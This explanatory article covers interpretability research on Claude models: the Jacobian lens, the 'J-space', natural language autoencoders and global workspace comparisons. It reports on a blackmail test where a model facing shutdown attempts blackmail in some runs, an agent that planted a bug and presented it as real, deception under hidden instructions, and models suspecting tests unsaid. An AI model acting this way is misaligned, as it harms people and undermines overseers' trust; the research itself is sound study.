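A model working out how many legs a spider has may represent "spider" even when it isn't about to write that word. The logit lens can miss that representation because it treats a middle layer as if it were the last one. The Jacobian lens instead estimates what the remaining layers would do with the activation.

To build it, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the residual stream at one layer would change the residual stream at the last layer, at the same token position and at all later ones. A table of derivatives, called a Jacobian matrix, describes this effect. They average the tables over 1,000 short texts:

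J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the last layer and position t′. E is the average over the texts and over all pairs of positions where t′ is the same as t or later. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual final steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

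W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is a rescaling step. The result is a ranking of every token in the vocabulary.

The averaging matters because an activation's effect depends on what the text calls for. Suppose the same small push towards "spider" changes the scores of three words as follows (the numbers are invented):

| What the text calls for | "spider" | "eight" | "silk" |
|---|---|---|---|
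| The number of legs | +0.2 | +0.9 | 0 |
| What the web is made of | +0.2 | 0 | +0.9 |
| The name of the animal | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +0.43 | +0.30 | +0.30 |

If we used only the text about legs, we would conclude that the activation stands for "eight". When we average over all the texts, "spider" ranks first. With 1,000 varied texts, the averages for the other two words would fall further, since few of the texts would be about legs or webs.

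The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a sum of enough of these directions could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that can be reproduced by adding only a few directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. The J-space part of an activation is the closest sum of this kind. These parts never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

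Readouts were mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they gave only the next word. Some readouts from the layers in between made no sense to the researchers. The lens also has no single entry for a concept that takes more than one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words.

### From soccer to rugby and from eight legs to six

The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" ranked high in the readout. When they replaced the part of the activations along the "Soccer" direction with an equal amount of "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

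This is not very surprising, because the lens picks out directions that make words more likely. A more informative test is whether the rest of the activation can produce the same report. Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors using Lindsey's method and split each one into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part held only 6–7% of the variance. At equal strength, swapping the J-space parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders. When the researchers also held the matching J-space contents fixed, swapping the remainders had no effect. Most of what a model represents about a concept therefore seems to reach its reports only through this small part.

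The J-space also helps explain how models name planted concepts. In a version of Lindsey's test, the researchers started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so the test measured only whether the model could name the thought. It named the right one in 54% of trials. When the researchers switched off the 1% of attention heads that were best at copying J-space contents from one position to another, the rate fell to 9%. Switching off random heads did not lower it.

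The J-space can also hold a step that the model never writes. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 continues with "8". The word "spider" appears in the readouts, though not in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, the answer changed to "6". Across 50 prompts of this type, swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

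Swapping the unspoken step took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers directly. If the "spider" direction already contained some of "eight", and the swap worked simply by inserting the new answer, both swaps should have worked at the same depth. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, examined this alternative explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. He and his collaborators reproduced the core results on Alibaba's open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He was persuaded overall, but on some of their prompts swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the step, so the alternative explanation may hold for some cases.

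Nanda also notes that the lens shows which quantities a model has computed, not how it computed them. When Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, its readouts show 21, then 42, then 49 at successive depths. A model that can report its J-space contents might therefore correctly say that it got 21 on the way to 49 without having access to how it added 4 and 17. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong answer when asked how it had added two numbers.

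To see what the J-space is needed for, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, and its scores on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage barely changed. When the removal covered the widest band of layers, it got almost none of the two-step questions right. It also did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating and writing sonnets.

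The model's performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, as we would expect if written steps can replace the J-space as a place to keep intermediate results. Tasks do not divide neatly into those that use the J-space and those that don't. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not involve the J-space, yet the paper reports a large drop on a trivia test.

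### Writing Spanish while answering "French"

A model has to use the fact that a passage is in Spanish both to continue the passage and to name its language. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model gets this fact from the same place for both tasks. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages that never named their own language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model processed the question.

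| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

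Over eight passages, the answers in the first four rows followed the swap almost every time, while the swap had little effect on the last two tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often for all the tasks. So a concept can be in the J-space without affecting the model's output, and finding a word there doesn't show that it caused the output.

The swap covered only the question, so the model could have continued the passage by attending to the Spanish text itself. It could also have named the language that way, but it used the swapped version instead.

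Another experiment used a swap at every position. To continue text whose lines all have roughly the same number of characters, a model has to keep track of line length. When Sonnet 4.5 continued one such passage, it broke the line in about the right place, and no numbers appeared in the readouts. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, it answered 46, and numbers appeared at 20 positions. When they asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although it never wrote a number.

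The researchers then replaced the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties throughout the J-space. The answers changed to 65 and "S", but the line break did not move. The results were similar across 11 passages. The model used one representation of the length to break the line and a different one to report the length.

The results for grammar were similar. When a sentence called for an adjective next, the model predicted one, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the readouts. If the researchers first asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" did appear while the model was reading the same sentence. Similarly, an English speaker says "a big red bus" and never "a red big bus", but may not know the rule.

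These results matter for any explanation given after the fact, because asking the question changes what the network represents. Suppose a user asks why a line ended where it did, and the model replies that the line had reached 46 characters. The explanation is faithful, since the length did determine the break. It may also be grounded, if the reportable number is a copy of the count that set the break. But Gurnee and colleagues changed only the reportable version. To show that the report is grounded, researchers would have to change the original count and check whether both the break and the report change.

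The model could bring the length into the J-space when asked, but there may be other causes that it can't bring in. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who also reviewed the paper, suggest that this is why Haiku gave a false account of how it added. They compare that account with people's explanations of choices they never made. They accept that the evidence is still thin. The J-space experiments used newer models and did not trace how a model explains a sum.

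Whether a model can report that a hint changed its answer may also depend on whether the hint is in the J-space. If a professor's recommendation is there when it changes the answer, the model could report the influence, and training it to be candid might be enough to make it do so. If the recommendation works by a route like the one that sets line breaks, even a candid model could leave it out of its explanation. Neither the Spanish experiment nor the one on line lengths involved a hint, so they don't show which case is more common.

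Researchers cannot yet predict which tasks will use the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that "automatic" processing could be defined as processing that does not depend on it. That would make the claim that automatic processing bypasses the J-space true by definition, so only experiments on particular tasks would tell us anything new.

In one follow-up experiment, a model needed an early representation of "France" to hold back the word and a later one to write it. The model read a passage that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. Dehaene and Naccache report that removing "France" from the earlier J-space layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it wrongly name France about five times as often when asked for a different country. Removing "France" from later layers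 made the model less likely to write the word in both tasks.

### Contents that the model leaves unsaid

A model can report a concept in its J-space but may never mention it. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then wrote the start of its reply so that it endorsed the option the model had rejected. Right after this opening, the word "BUT" in capitals became prominent in the readouts, yet the model argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases. When the opening instead contained a factual mistake or gave someone else an absurd preference, the model argued for it only 3% of the time.

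In another test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The test is meant to show whether the model will blackmail him. While the model was still reading the emails, the readouts included "leverage" and "blackmail", and also "fake" and "fictional".

The unmodified model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words. The share of runs in which the model mentioned a test fell to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7%. In most of the others it still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. So if the unmodified model had explained its refusals only by its ethics, the explanation would have been true of most runs but would have left out the model's representation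 of the situation as fake, which mattered in a few.

Nanda offers a simpler explanation for part of this. Removing the directions also stops the model from writing words such as "fake", and a model that has just written that a scenario is fake tends to continue differently from one that has not. The effect may therefore have come partly from the text rather than from a belief the model did not write down. He still expects such a belief to have had some effect, since the model did not attempt blackmail even in the runs where it never mentioned a test.

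The readouts sometimes seem to contain comments on the model's own state. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something while copying a sentence, the forbidden concept usually appeared in the readouts anyway. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% before post-training. Neither kind of word appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. The model may have been noticing its failure, but the instruction alone could also have produced these words, and Gurnee and colleagues have not shown that the failure caused them.

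### Practising an explanation that nobody asks for

If a model reasons with the same representations that it uses for reports, then training it to say different things should also change what it does. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They interrupted the model partway through 10,000 tasks with questions such as what the most honest thing to do would be. The model wrote each reflection using principles from Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. The researchers then removed the principles from the text and trained the model to produce the reflections without them, but did not train it on the tasks themselves.

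In the two tests that followed, nobody interrupted the model or asked it to reflect. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one to report. The model was asked for a progress summary, which scored 0 if it admitted that the bug was planted and 1 if it presented the bug as real. The other test gave the model 100 professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive the user.

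| Version of Haiku 4.5 | Planted bug (dishonesty score) | Hidden instructions (deception score) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Original, ethics words removed from the J-space | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Trained on reflections | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Trained, ethics words removed from the J-space | 0.22 | 0.23 |

After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in readouts taken before the model had written anything. Removing the directions for these words undid nearly all of the improvement on the planted bugs and part of the improvement on the hidden instructions. So the trained concepts affected the model's behaviour in conversations where it never stated them.

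If training a model to explain itself makes its explanations match its behaviour better, the explanations may have become more accurate, or the behaviour may have changed to fit what the model learned to say. Researchers need to measure the behaviour before and after training to tell the difference.

### Turning activations into sentences

A list of single words can include "spider" and "legs" without showing how they are related. Natural language autoencoders produce whole sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser, V, receives one activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor, R, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the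 average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version:

loss = E ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reconstructor learns by correcting its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes descriptions that lead to better reconstructions more probable. Unlike training a model on correct explanations of itself, this method doesn't require anyone to know those explanations in advance.

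Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the rebuilt activations by the share of variance in the originals that they capture. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Their autoencoders reached 0.6–0.8.

The loss doesn't require the verbaliser to write readable English. As Dubach points out in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, it could write gibberish or a hidden code that the reconstructor can decode. The researchers discouraged this by first training both modules on summaries of ordinary text, and by penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point.

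In one check, the researchers returned to the couplet about the carrot, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and had the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions back into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's own activation, and the model wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This worked only about half the time, but it shows the description contained something the model was using.

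The method also helped researchers trace a problem in an early version of Opus 4.6 to its training data. The model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. In the case they examined most closely, the descriptions repeatedly suggested, well before the reply began, that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The model could hardly have given this explanation itself, because a model has no record of its training documents.

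The descriptions also suggested that Claude sometimes suspected it was being tested without writing this. According to Noqta (2026), signs of suspicion appeared in about 16% of tests involving destructive code and 26% of coding benchmark problems, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found fewer signs when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. These differences are what we would expect if the method was detecting suspicion, although nobody can directly observe what the model believed to check the descriptions against it.

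The verbaliser is a language model, and it can make things up. When a text mentioned a historical dynasty, a description might name a king who did not appear in the text. The training may encourage this, since naming a king could help the reconstructor produce an activation suited to that dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme of a description was usually right even when its details were wrong, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

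Checking a description of an activation against the text the model is reading catches only some errors. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the model is reading a recipe. The description is probably wrong, but we can't rule out that the model was representing dogs for some reason. A claim about an unspoken belief can't be checked against the text, so it needs support from another method, such as changing the activation and observing what the model does.

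Even a correct description doesn't show that the original model could have given it. The verbaliser had special training and received the activation directly, whereas a model in ordinary use has to get the information into its own reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method especially suited to audits, where a description can suggest what to investigate. They checked the conclusions of their case studies with independent methods.

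### The comparison with a global workspace

The division between reportable and automatic processing resembles one that neuroscientists have proposed for people. In global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced in the 1980s, the brain contains many specialised systems that work in parallel and outside awareness. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all of these systems. A person can then talk about it, keep it in mind and use it for new purposes.

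Some J-space results fit this well. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent, so several operations were using the same representation. Of 192 such swaps, involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 produced the expected answer, and 101 did when the swap was made at double strength. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Anthropic also reports that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones.

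Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory's account of the brain, call the finding a landmark. Their first draft also listed what was missing, and Anthropic ran further tests in response. In the brain, a faint stimulus either fades away or triggers a sudden, widespread burst of activity, which the theory calls ignition. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar by placing a blend of two country names' embeddings at the end of sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From just over a third of the way through the network, they settled close to the activations for one country or the other.

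The J-space also had a limited capacity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in it at any moment. Dehaene and Naccache still see large differences between the model and the brain. The brain sustains its workspace with loops of activity, which a transformer lacks within a forward pass. They also note that Claude has no body and that conversations don't change its weights.

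Butlin and colleagues, who study the possible consciousness and moral status of AI systems, accept that some representations are specially available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these form one system, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it. The lens selects directions for their effects on later output, so their wide influence may partly reflect how they were selected. The paper also found no clear counterpart to the brain's specialised systems. Nanda is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results but takes no firm position on whether it is a workspace. The weaker claim, that some representations are specially available, is enough for the question of what a model can say about the causes of its outputs.

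Dehaene and Naccache disagree more with Butlin and colleagues about consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache think that being conscious of something just means that it has entered a global workspace, and they expect the separate puzzle of felt experience to disappear as the mechanisms become clearer. Butlin and colleagues regard the results as the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that interpretability research has produced, but they remain highly uncertain whether models feel anything. They point out that global workspace theory was designed to separate conscious from unconscious states in people, so it could leave out conditions that every person meets and a language model does not, such as having a living body.

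A model's descriptions of its experience do little to settle whether it has any. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed part of the J-space while Claude narrated its stream of consciousness, Claude's language became flat and mechanical. The same happened when Claude described a person waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space seems to supply the concepts for writing about experience, whether or not the writer has any.
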